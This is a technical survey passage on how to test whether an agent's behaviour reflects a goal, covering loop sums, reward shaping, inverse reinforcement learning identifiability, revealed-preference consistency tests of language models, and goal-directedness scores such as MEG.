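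$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\left\{\frac{r(s,a) + \gamma\langle V(s')\rangle - V(s)}{\lambda}\right\},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state. Suppose that each action leads with certainty to one neighbouring state, and that the agent can make every move in both directions. If we write $r(s \to s')$ for the reward of a move, the formula implies

$$\lambda\log\frac{P_{ss'}}{P_{s's}} = r(s \to s') - r(s' \to s) + (1+\gamma)\bigl[V(s') - V(s)\bigr].$$

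Around a closed loop, the differences in $V$ cancel, so $\lambda$ times the loop sum is the total reward for one forward lap minus the total reward for one backward lap, without discounting. A reward that depends only on the state has the same total over both laps, because they visit the same rooms. The loop sum is then zero, and the agent obeys detailed balance.

For this kind of agent, a loop sum measures how much more rewarding one direction around the loop is than the other. The earlier ring agent, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, has a loop sum of 1.53. If it is soft-optimal with $\lambda = 1$, a clockwise lap must yield 1.53 more reward than an anticlockwise one.

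### Hunger, thirst and tiredness

An agent can also go around a ring of rooms repeatedly because of needs that the observer doesn't record. Suppose one room has food, one has water and one has a bed. Hunger, thirst and tiredness each grow by 1 per step and drop to 0 when the agent visits the matching room. The reward is minus the sum of the three needs, so it depends only on the state, as long as the state includes the needs as well as the room.

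Each need equals the number of steps since the agent last visited that room. The agent can visit only one room at a time, so the three needs always differ and add up to at least 3. An agent that laps the ring keeps the sum at 3. If it turned back, it would return to the room it had just left while the third room's need grew to 3, and the sum would be 4. Once the agent has begun to lap, continuing in the same direction is therefore the only optimal behavior.

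An observer who records only the room would correctly conclude that no reward based on the room alone explains the lapping. Adding the needs to the state removes the conflict, but it doesn't turn the loop into an open path, whereas recording the tank's level did so for the water carrier. The full state still repeats every three steps, so no fixed function of it can rise at every step. The agent laps because its hunger grows even if it stands still, so it can't keep the full state constant.

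### Subtracting the passive dynamics

The environment can also carry the agent around a loop. Control theorists use the term *passive dynamics* for the motion that would occur without the agent's influence. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) gives the example of a pole balanced on a cart, where the passive dynamics are how the pole moves when nobody pushes the cart.

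In a *linearly solvable* problem, the agent can change the passive transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s)$, but it pays a cost equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones. It also pays a cost that depends on the state. *Goal Kernel Planning* (2020) describes the solution:

$$P(s' \mid s) = \frac{p(s' \mid s)\,z(s')}{G(s)}, \qquad z(s) = e^{-\text{cost-to-go}(s)}.$$

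The cost-to-go is the lowest expected future cost from a state, and $G(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factors $z$ and $G$ cancel around any loop, so the agent's loop sum equals that of the passive dynamics.

Suppose a moving floor moves an idle agent between rooms with the same transition probabilities as the ring agent, so that its loop sum is 1.53. If the agent then starts to favour one room, where $z$ is twice as large as in each of the other two, all its transition probabilities change but the loop sum is still 1.53. The analyst should therefore record the same loop with the agent idle and test whether the two loop sums differ.

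### Quadratic effort

In continuous space, let the drift be $f = b + u$, where $b$ is the passive drift and $u$ is the agent's own contribution, called the *control*. Suppose the agent loses reward at a rate

$$c(x) + \tfrac12\,u^\top R\,u.$$

Here $c(x)$ is the cost of being at $x$, and the second term is the cost of effort. The matrix $R$, which is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, sets that cost in each direction. Suppose also that the agent can push in every direction and that pushing doesn't affect the noise.

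If $V(x)$ is the value function, the best expected future reward from $x$, then pushing by $u$ raises the value at a rate $u \cdot \nabla V$. The agent therefore maximises

$$u\cdot\nabla V - \tfrac12\,u^\top R\,u.$$

No other part of the problem depends on $u$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$R\,u = \nabla V.$$

So $Ru$ has zero curl and sums to zero around every closed path. To test this, the analyst estimates the drift as described earlier, subtracts the passive drift and multiplies the remainder by $R$.

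The walker with a sideways push shows why the subtraction matters. If the walker is a swimmer and the push comes from a whirlpool, then $u = (-x_1, -x_2)$. With $R$ equal to the identity matrix, $Ru$ is the gradient of $-\tfrac12|x|^2$. If the water is still, the swimmer supplies the push, and $Ru$ has a curl of $2w$. In that case, no other constant $R$ would make $Ru$ a gradient, because a path that winds into a resting point can't follow a gradient in any smooth metric.

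Chernyak, Chertkov and colleagues (2013), in *Stochastic Optimal Control as Non-equilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, extend the theory to agents that also pay or earn something for moving. If the agent earns $a(x)\cdot dx$ for a small movement $dx$, their solution becomes

$$R\,u = \nabla V + a.$$

The sum of $Ru$ around a closed path is then the reward the agent gets for one lap. For the swimmer in still water with $w = 0.5$, a circle of radius 1 gives $2\pi w \approx 3.14$, in the same units as the penalty on effort. A failed test can therefore still be used to estimate how much reward would explain the circling.

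On a ring, $a$ can have zero curl everywhere and still add up to a nonzero total over each lap, as in the earlier example of the angle round a missing point. Chernyak and colleagues calculated how to keep a particle circling a ring at a given rate with the least control effort when the passive force varies from place to place. The optimal control changed both the steady push and the part of the force that has a potential. An analyst who subtracted only a constant push would therefore not recover the original potential.

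A test for a net current can replace the test on $Ru$ if there is no passive drift and effort is cheapest in the noisiest directions, with $R$ proportional to $D^{-1}$. In other cases the two tests can disagree. The result $Ru = \nabla V$ itself can fail for several reasons:

- **Effort is not quadratic.** An agent with a fixed top speed and no other cost of effort heads straight up the slope of $V$ at full speed. It ascends steadily, but its velocity field usually has a curl.
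- **The analyst has the wrong $R$.** The swimmer who responds three times as strongly to north-south slopes has a curl if $R$ is the identity, but none if pushing north or south costs a third as much.
- **The agent can't push in every direction.** A driver controls acceleration but not position directly. The optimal control then reveals only the slope of $V$ with respect to velocity, and any smooth control could be such a slope, so the test cannot fail.
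- **The agent's actions change the noise.** The agent then also takes into account how the extra noise affects its future reward.
- **The value depends on something unrecorded.** With a deadline or a moving target, $Ru$ is a gradient at each moment. Averaging over different moments can create a curl.
- **The agent is not optimal.** A trained policy may have errors that no reward explains.

### Potential shaping as a gradient

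*Potential shaping* adds a term to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is any bounded function of the state. Over an infinite run, the discounted terms telescope to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that no other added term does this in every possible environment.

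Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, turn this into a version of calculus. They define the gradient of $\Phi$ as the shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, and the line integral of a reward along a path as its discounted return. They call a reward *conservative* if all infinite paths from the same start have the same return, and prove that this holds exactly when the reward is the gradient of a bounded potential. They also strengthen the 1999 result by showing that shaping is still the only safe addition if the designer knows that some moves are impossible, such as jumps across a grid, as long as the agent's actions could control which of the remaining moves occurs.

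With discounting, the rewards around a closed loop need not sum to zero, even when the reward is a gradient. For example, a constant reward of 1 is a gradient in this sense, with $\Phi = -10$ everywhere when $\gamma = 0.9$, but a lap of three rooms earns $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$. Jenner and colleagues therefore define the curl as the difference between the discounted rewards of two two-step paths that start in the same state and end in the same state. If any two moves from a state can be followed by moves to a common state, zero curl everywhere implies that the reward is conservative.

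This curl describes the reward, not the agent's motion. Suppose room A gives a reward of 1 and the other rooms give 0. Staying in A for a step and then moving to B yields a return of $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$, while moving to B at once and staying there yields 1. The curl is 0.9, even though an optimal agent stays in A. Under the condition above, if the reward has no curl, the agent has no reason to prefer any policy.

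To compare rewards, it helps to pick one standard representative from all those that differ by shaping. Jenner and colleagues use the *divergence*, which with equal weights on all states and moves is

$$(\operatorname{div} r)(s) = \sum_{\text{moves out of } s} r \;-\; \gamma\sum_{\text{moves into } s} r.$$

Every reward is the sum of a gradient and a unique reward with zero divergence. The second part is the representative of the reward's class, and it has the smallest sum of squares of any reward in that class. For the agent that earns 1 for each clockwise step on a ring of three rooms, the representative is $2/3$ for a clockwise step and $-1/3$ for staying or going anticlockwise. The analyst chooses the weights on states and moves, and other weights can give another representative.

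### Which rewards fit the same behavior

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer an agent's reward from its behavior. Even perfect knowledge of the policy and the surroundings leaves many candidates. For a soft-optimal agent, Cao and colleagues show that one can choose any function $v$ of the state and set

$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

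The agent's policy is optimal for this reward, and $v$ is its value function. Every reward that fits has this form. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The remaining $n$ numbers are the values of $v$.

Setting $v = 0$ makes the reward $\lambda\log\pi$, which explains the agent's behavior using only the agent's own policy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this reward as a simple representative of the class. Economists found a version of the ambiguity well before the machine-learning work, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to general state and action spaces,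 where one can also change the reward on events with zero probability.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward depend on the next state as well. A soft-optimal policy then determines the reward except for potential shaping and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. All the rewards consistent with the policy rank policies in the same order, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. If the agent is strictly optimal and never makes random choices, more rewards are consistent with its policy, and they can rank the non-optimal policies differently.

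The analyst has to add an assumption to get a single reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that different algorithms use different rules to pick one reward from the class. The earliest rule was to pick a reward under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by a margin. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the reward is sparse or has a simple matrix structure. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) fixes the average reward over actions in each state in advance, which makes the solution unique.

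If we assume that staying put has zero reward, the ring agent with $\lambda = 1$ has a reward of 0.92 for a clockwise step and 0.41 for an anticlockwise one. The zero-divergence representative has rewards of 0.48 and $-0.04$ for these steps, and $-0.44$ for staying. The anticlockwise reward is therefore positive in one case and negative in the other. But in both, the total reward for a clockwise lap is 1.53 higher than for an anticlockwise lap, because shaping cancels from this difference. The loop sum is one of the few facts about the reward that doesn't depend on the choice of representative.

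### Other environments and other discount factors

A reward that fits in one environment can fail badly in another. Skalse and Abate prove that even a slight change in the transition probabilities or the discount factor can put two equally good candidate rewards as far apart as possible, where distance measures how much an agent could lose by following the wrong one.

The reason is that the candidates can contain very large terms that cancel only in the original environment. Suppose an action leads to room X or room Y with equal probability. Rewards of 1,000 for X and $-1{,}000$ for Y then average to zero. If the probability of X rises to 0.51, they add 20 to the action's expected reward. Similarly, if the discount factor changes from $\gamma_1$ to $\gamma_2$, a shaping term leaves behind a reward of $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\Phi(s')$, and $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large.

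Because of the same sensitivity, observing the agent under different conditions can narrow the class. If two soft-optimal agents have the same reward but different discount factors or surroundings, each policy gives a formula for the reward in terms of its own unknown value function. Equating the formulas gives $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknowns. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows that these equations determine the reward up to a constant exactly when their matrix has rank $2n - 1$. The paper also warns that small errors in estimated transition probabilities can change the rank.

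Cao and colleagues illustrated this with a random problem of 10 states and 5 actions. They first fitted rewards to one policy, with a discount factor of 0.95, from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the optimal policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the fits consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller. Amin and Singh (2016) prove in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an experimenter who can choose the environments freely needs only a logarithmic number of them to recover the reward as fully as possible.

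Some parts of a reward remain hidden from all such experiments. Suppose an agent earns a bonus on rainy days, and nothing it does affects the weather. The bonus never changes its choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that a variable like this, which depends only on its own past, prevents us from identifying the reward, however many agents we observe. Another example is an agent that must alternate between white and black rooms. It spends half its time in white rooms whatever it does, so a bonus for white rooms has no effect on its choices.

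The analyst also needs to know the discount factors. In a small example in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), exactly one reward, up to a constant, fitted two policies for each pair of discount factors tried. About 40% of these rewards led to large errors in new tasks, so a unique solution is not evidence that the assumed discount factors are right. Skalse and Abate find that a wrong value of the randomness $\lambda$ does little harm because it only rescales the reward, but they prove that the same is not true of a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

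### What a fitted potential contains

When all loop sums are zero, the analyst can reconstruct an objective $h$ from the ratios of forward to backward moves. For a soft-optimal agent with a state-based reward $r(s)$ and one certain action per neighbour, the formula for those ratios gives

$$h(s) = \frac{(1+\gamma)V(s) - r(s)}{\lambda} + \text{constant}.$$

This is a mixture of the value function and the reward, and the reward enters with a minus sign.

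Consider a corridor of three rooms, A, B and C, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The rewards in the rooms are 0.08, 0 and 0.92, and the agent can stay or move to an adjacent room. From A it moves to B with probability $2/3$. From B it moves to A with probability $1/7$ and to C with probability $4/7$. From C it moves to B with probability $1/3$. In the long run it spends 7% of its time in A, 34% in B and 59% in C.

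| Change in | From A to B | From B to C |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | $-0.08$ | $+0.92$ |
| Value function | $+0.77$ | $+0.77$ |
| Fitted objective $h$ | $+1.54$ | $+0.54$ |

The fitted objective rises most steeply from room A to room B, even though the reward falls between them. Room B has the lowest reward, but the agent often passes through it because it leads to room C.

Because these moves are certain and the reward depends only on the state, a result by Cao and colleagues implies that the analyst can recover the reward from this single policy, up to a constant, if they know $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. If the analyst wrongly assumes $\gamma = 0.5$, the same transition probabilities make room A appear to be the worst, with the reward rising by 0.54 from A to B and by 1.54 from B to C.

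The layout of the rooms determines how much of the reward appears in $h$. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent gives no weight to future rewards, so it picks exits at random even if one room has a reward of 100. The fitted objective is then the logarithm of the number of exits, counting staying put as one, and contains no information about the reward. At the other extreme, if the agent can reach every state from every other in one step, $V$ equals $r$ plus a constant, and $h = \gamma r/\lambda$ plus a constant. A soft-optimal agent's next state then doesn't depend on its current one. The language model that ignores its prompt fits this case exactly, with a reward of $(\lambda/\gamma)\log q$ for an answer of frequency $q$, but so would a model with any other set of answer frequencies.

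In continuous space, if there is no passive drift and $R$ is proportional to $D^{-1}$, the fitted objective is proportional to the value function, which still isn't the reward. For example, suppose an agent has equal noise and equal costs of effort in all directions, and pulls itself toward a point with strength 1 from the east or west and strength 3 from the north or south. Its value function curves three times as sharply north-south as east-west, but without discounting, the cost $c(x)$ that makes this behavior optimal curves nine times as sharply. A value function also describes only what the agent should do under the present conditions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) cautions that a value function learned under one set of dynamics may not be usable under another, whereas a correctly identified reward can be.

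## How the loop test compares with other tests of goal-directedness

Economists also test whether any objective could explain someone's behavior, but they look at purchases instead of movements. When prices change, a shopper's purchases can contradict one another in a way that rules out every ranking of the baskets of goods, so the economist doesn't need to guess what the shopper likes. Researchers now give this test to language models, and they have also developed measures that score how goal-directed an agent is.

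### Choices that contradict each other

Suppose an agent has 10 credits a day to spend on web searches and test runs. On Monday a search costs 1 credit and a test run costs 2, and the agent buys 2 searches and 4 test runs. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it buys 5 searches and no test runs.

| | Cost of Monday's basket | Cost of Tuesday's basket |
|---|---|---|
| At Monday's prices | 10 (chosen) | 5 |
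| At Tuesday's prices | 8 | 10 (chosen) |

On Monday the agent could have bought Tuesday's basket and had 5 credits left to buy more. If it prefers more to less, it must rank Monday's basket strictly higher. On Tuesday it could have bought Monday's basket with 2 credits to spare, so it must also rank Tuesday's basket strictly higher. No objective can rank each basket strictly above the other.

An agent that chooses basket $x_t$ at prices $p_t$ reveals that it likes $x_t$ at least as much as any basket $x_s$ it could have afforded, meaning any with $p_t \cdot x_s \le p_t \cdot x_t$. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) forbids a chain of such preferences that returns to its starting point if, at one or more links, the agent could have afforded the next basket with money left over.

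In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that this condition is all one needs to check. As Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality*, a finite list of choices satisfies GARP exactly when there is a continuous, increasing and concave *utility function*, an objective defined on baskets, for which every choice was the best the agent could afford. This is also equivalent to the existence of numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t > 0$ such that, for every pair of choices,

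$$u_s - u_t \le \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

Here $u_t$ is the utility of the basket $x_t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the value of an extra credit at the time. In the example, the inequalities are

$$u_{\text{Tue}} - u_{\text{Mon}} \le -5\lambda_{\text{Mon}}, \qquad u_{\text{Mon}} - u_{\text{Tue}} \le -2\lambda_{\text{Tue}}.$$

Adding them gives $0 \le -5\lambda_{\text{Mon}} - 2\lambda_{\text{Tue}}$, which is impossible.

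The utilities cancel round the cycle as heights cancel round a closed path, so cyclic choices correspond to loops. Afriat called his condition "cyclical consistency", and *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) credits the economist Hal Varian with showing that it is equivalent to GARP. The condition is both necessary and sufficient, as Kolmogorov's criterion is for loop sums. Andrews points out that once an agent's choices satisfy GARP, no further test of the same data can reject the hypothesis that it maximises some utility. That utility is not unique, and it can be one nobody would want.

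### Measuring how far the choices are from consistent

One careless purchase can violate GARP, so economists usually report a score. The most common is Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI), the largest fraction $e$ at which the contradictions disappear if a basket counts as affordable only when it costs at most $e$ times what the agent spent. In the example, Tuesday's basket would have cost half of what the agent spent on Monday, at Monday's prices, and Monday's basket would have cost 0.8 of what it spent on Tuesday, at Tuesday's prices. Once $e$ drops below 0.8, Monday's basket no longer counts as affordable on Tuesday, which breaks the cycle, so the index is 0.8. An agent that satisfies GARP scores 1.

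The index applies the same fraction to every budget, although tightening only Tuesday's would have been enough here. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) therefore describes it as one way of combining separate adjustments, and mentions a variant by Varian. Another approach measures how much money a trader could extract from the agent. A trader who bought each basket at the other day's prices and sold it to the agent would spend 13 credits and collect 20, a profit of 35% of sales.

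Andrews notes that the CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if another basket cost exactly what the agent spent. Drawing prices at random from a continuous range makes such ties practically impossible. The money-based measures detect every violation, but their values can jump when a choice changes slightly.

A high score means little if the budgets left little room for a contradiction. Suppose an agent splits its credits at random on both days. Its choices contradict each other only if it spends less than a third of Monday's credits on searches and more than two thirds of Tuesday's. This happens one time in nine, so the agent would pass this two-day test eight times out of nine. If both prices had doubled instead, no pair of choices that used up the budgets could have failed. In the real shopping records used in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025), the power to detect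 violations differs between consumers because they faced different budgets.

### Choices made partly at random

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a cycle in a single set of answers may be chance. An evaluator can ask for many answers to each question and test the probabilities instead. Suppose an agent chooses between options A, B and C in pairs, and picks each option with a probability that depends on a fixed utility $u$:

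$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} = \frac{u_A - u_B}{\lambda}.$$

The loop sum for choices, which adds the log-ratios for A over B, B over C and C over A, is then zero. If the agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.7 each, the sum is $3\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 2.54$. With about 23 answers per pair, a test at the 5% level would detect this departure from zero nine times out of ten.

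That test assumes a particular kind of randomness. An agent might instead draw a complete ranking each time, choosing equally among A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Every ranking is consistent, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. The sum of log-ratios is $3\log 2 \approx 2.08$. No mixture of rankings can push the three probabilities above a total of 2, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices. Three probabilities of 0.7 add up to 2.1, so they also rule out mixtures, but an evaluator would need about 540 answers per pair to show it. For budget data with measurement errors, Victor Aguiar and Nail Kashaev published a statistical version of the test in 2021. It checks whether error-free choices that satisfy the theory could have produced the observed ones.

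The order of the options can also create a cycle. A model that always picks the first option will choose A from "A or B", B from "B or C" and C from "C or A". *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) checks for this using the probabilities that a model gives to the answer labels. The check requires an indifferent model to give each label a probability of one half. It also requires the model to put all its probability on the available labels, since any other answer doesn't express a preference.

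### Results for language models

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), the first test of this kind on a language model, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a set of 25 budget decisions in each of four areas: risk, time, sharing and food. According to Andrews, the model's average index was above 0.997 in every area, higher than people's in comparable experiments.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four newer models. In the risk task, a model divided 100 points between two accounts, one of which, chosen at random, would pay out. In the sharing task, it divided the points between itself and another player. The exchange rates changed from round to round. Each model completed the 25 rounds 100 times.

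| | Average CCEI, risk | Average CCEI, sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Range of averages in studies of people | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

Simulated agents that chose at random scored significantly lower than all four models, so the budgets were varied enough to expose contradictions. The two smaller models became less consistent when they had to make all 25 decisions in one reply or pick from a list of options, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did not. Telling a model to act as someone of a given age, gender or occupation did not affect consistency. But Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which specialised roles such as "biotechnology expert" reduced consistency substantially. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also concludes that results vary with the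 prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

Scores so close to 1 make it hard to compare models, and all of these models are now well behind the best ones. Andrews suggests using more goods and more budgets, which would tire people but is easy with a language model. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) goes beyond shopping by having models answer the same moral survey repeatedly with different sets of permitted answers, which take the place of budgets. Andrews knows of no one who has tested language models on the condition for choices under uncertainty, which requires that a single set of beliefs and a single utility can explain all of an agent's bets.

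Choice tests are more direct than loop tests because the evaluator knows what the agent turned down, which a log of its movements usually doesn't show. But a model's answers to hypothetical budget questions may be weak evidence of what it pursues when it edits files or runs programs.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Neither GARP nor the loop test can show that an agent has a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes a more positive approach, with a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). The score is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

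MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese placed at random to its left or right. Suppose the mouse runs toward the cheese 80% of the time. To judge whether it is after the cheese, one needs to know what a cheese-seeking mouse would do, and that depends on how competent it is. They therefore consider every possible level of success. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it but is otherwise as random as possible, so that the only assumptions are the goal and the level of competence.

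In a Markov decision process, these are the soft-optimal policies of the previous section. Write $\pi_\beta$ for the policy with *rationality* $\beta = 1/\lambda$, and let $k$ be the number of actions available at each step. The score for a utility $U$ is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \left\langle \sum_t \left[\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log\frac1k\right]\right\rangle,$$

where the average is over the agent's own behavior. It measures how much better the goal predicts the agent's actions than random guessing does.

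The mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, and the best prediction is a policy that does the same. Its average log-probability is $0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 \approx -0.50$, compared with $\log\tfrac12 \approx -0.69$ for guessing, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The maximum is taken over negative values of $\beta$ too, which describe an agent that tries to minimize $U$, and such a policy predicts this mouse perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the behavior is to be an accident. A mouse must be as sensitive to the cheese to miss it every time as to find it every time. They suggest that anyone who objects can put a minus sign on the scores of agents that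 do worse than chance.

If the utility is unknown, the score is the highest that any utility in a chosen class achieves. MacDermott and colleagues represent the class with a neural network and adjust it by gradient ascent. The search can miss the best utility, so the result is a lower bound on the score. If the utility may depend on the agent's actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum possible score, because some such utility always fits it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against scoring a language model on the text it writes. If the class leaves out what the agent cares about, the score can be misleadingly low.

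In a small windy grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, the agent's score on the measure fell toward zero for every utility considered as its moves became more random. A second experiment enlarged the goal from one square to four, using an optimal agent each time. The score for the true utility fell, because more policies did well by luck. The score for an unknown utility stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than the true utility did.

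The evaluator must run other policies in the agent's environment to compute the score, so logs alone are not enough. The score also reflects only the situations the agent encountered, so two policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different places.

### Separating effort from ability

An agent may score low because it is incapable rather than because it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this by comparing an agent's result with what it could have achieved:

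$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{random result}}.$$

If random stacking gives a tower 14 cm high, full use of the agent's abilities would give 18 cm, and the agent builds one of 17 cm, its score is 0.75.

In one task from Everitt and colleagues, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. To find out what the model is capable of, they first ask it only to estimate the height of one block, and they record its errors. They then simulate an agent that makes the same errors and picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

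Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. On the measuring tasks, the shortfalls for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were small enough that they could be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little.

The measure assumes that a small task requires less motivation than a large one. It also covers only the goal stated in the prompt, so a model that learned in training to keep its answers short could lose points while pursuing brevity very effectively. By contrast, GARP and the loop test allow for any objective that depends on what the evaluator recorded.

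Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. Some of their examples concern goals that an agent cannot influence. In a maze with no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese behaves like one that doesn't, and a stone that craves cheese behaves like any other stone. MEG already gives zero in these cases. Their objection that the same behavior can fit both narrow and broad goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese in one maze may want that piece, any cheese, or any food. They conclude that a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues take much the same view, describing MEG as the evidence for goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides.

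### Classifying policies by the rewards they suit

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for features that set policies trained on rewards apart from arbitrary ones. They generate policies in three ways:

- *Random policy*: pick an action at random for each state.
- *Random reward*: give every state or transition a random reward, then find a policy that is close to optimal for it.
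- *Sparse reward*: do the same, but give only a few states or transitions a reward far from zero.

A classifier then learns to tell which of two methods produced a policy. If both methods are equally likely and the classifier gives a policy probability $q$ of coming from the reward-based one, the policy's goal-directedness is $q/(1-q)$, so a probability of 0.9 gives a score of 9. In theory, this ratio is high for policies that are optimal for an unusually large share of rewards.

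Their first experiment used 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions, where the agent could always stay in place. The most informative feature was how often the policy stayed put. Policies that stayed put less often were more likely to come from a reward, as were policies that passed through states with many exits. By the first feature alone, a guard who never stops walking would look more goal-directed than an agent that goes straight to its destination and stays there.

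The method did less well in Taxi, a simple game in which a cab delivers a passenger. The classifier learned to distinguish policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on dense ones, but Xu and Rivera report that their tests of whether it had learned anything more general were inconclusive. In one of these tests, they changed 70 to 80 actions in trained policies so that the cab got stuck in loops. The classifier rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals, though a test for loops would have separated them easily.

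Another experiment compared two fine-tuned versions of the language model Llama-2-7B. One learned from its errors on every token, and the other from its errors on only one or ten random tokens. A classifier that read the models' internal activations could tell them apart, even on a different set of mathematics problems. But learning from fewer tokens is not the same as having a simpler goal, so the classifier may have detected only the effects of the training method.

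### What each test needs and what it can refute

| Test | What the evaluator needs | Main assumptions | What it can refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop test | A record of states that recur | Fixed rules; the state includes what matters | That the motion is balanced or follows a gradient, for any objective |
| GARP | Choices, prices and budgets | Fixed tastes; more is better | That the agent maximises any utility |
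| MEG | The agent's behavior and access to its environment | The utility depends on the chosen variables | Nothing outright, since a low score is only a lack of evidence |
| Effort relative to ability | A stated goal and separate tests of each skill | Small tasks show full ability | That the agent makes full use of its abilities |
| Policy classifier | The whole policy and many policies to compare it with | The comparison policies are typical of agents with goals | Nothing outright |

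### Four cases

An observer records only positions in four example systems: a ball that jitters at the bottom of a bowl of warm fluid, a guard who walks clockwise through three rooms all night, a walker who stays or moves to either neighbouring room with equal probability, and a planner that goes straight to room C and stays there.

| Case | Loop test | Choice test | MEG for a utility based on position |
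|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Passes | Cannot be applied | Depends on whether its moves count as choices |
| Patrolling guard | Fails | Fails if walking costs anything | 0 |
| Random walker | Passes | Usually fails, given enough budgets | 0 |
| Competent planner | Passes | Passes | 1.10 per step, the maximum |

The loop test cannot distinguish agents with goals from things without them. The ball and the random walker pass, like the marble and the staggering walker in the first section. The planner passes because its record contains no loop. The guard is the only one that fails, even though it has an obvious purpose. After 100 laps, its log contains 300 clockwise moves and no counterclockwise ones.

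In the choice test, the guard prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. As with the laps in the previous section, indifference between the rooms explains this only if the guard doesn't mind walking. The random walker's row in the table is for a walker that also splits its budgets at random. The choice test can't be applied to the ball, which never selects one option over another.

The guard's MEG score follows from a result in the previous section. Each room can be reached from every other in one step, so a soft-optimal agent whose utility depends only on the room picks its next room with the same probabilities $q_A$, $q_B$ and $q_C$ wherever it is. The guard enters all three rooms equally often, so the average log-probability of the guard's moves is

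$$\tfrac13\left(\log q_A + \log q_B + \log q_C\right) \le \log\tfrac13.$$

Random guessing already achieves $\log\tfrac13$, so over whole laps the score is zero for every utility that depends only on the guard's position. If the utility may also depend on the direction of each move, the score rises to $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ per step, the same as the planner's. Both MEG and the loop test therefore show that the guard's position alone doesn't explain the patrol. Their results differ for the random walker, which passes the loop test but scores zero on MEG.

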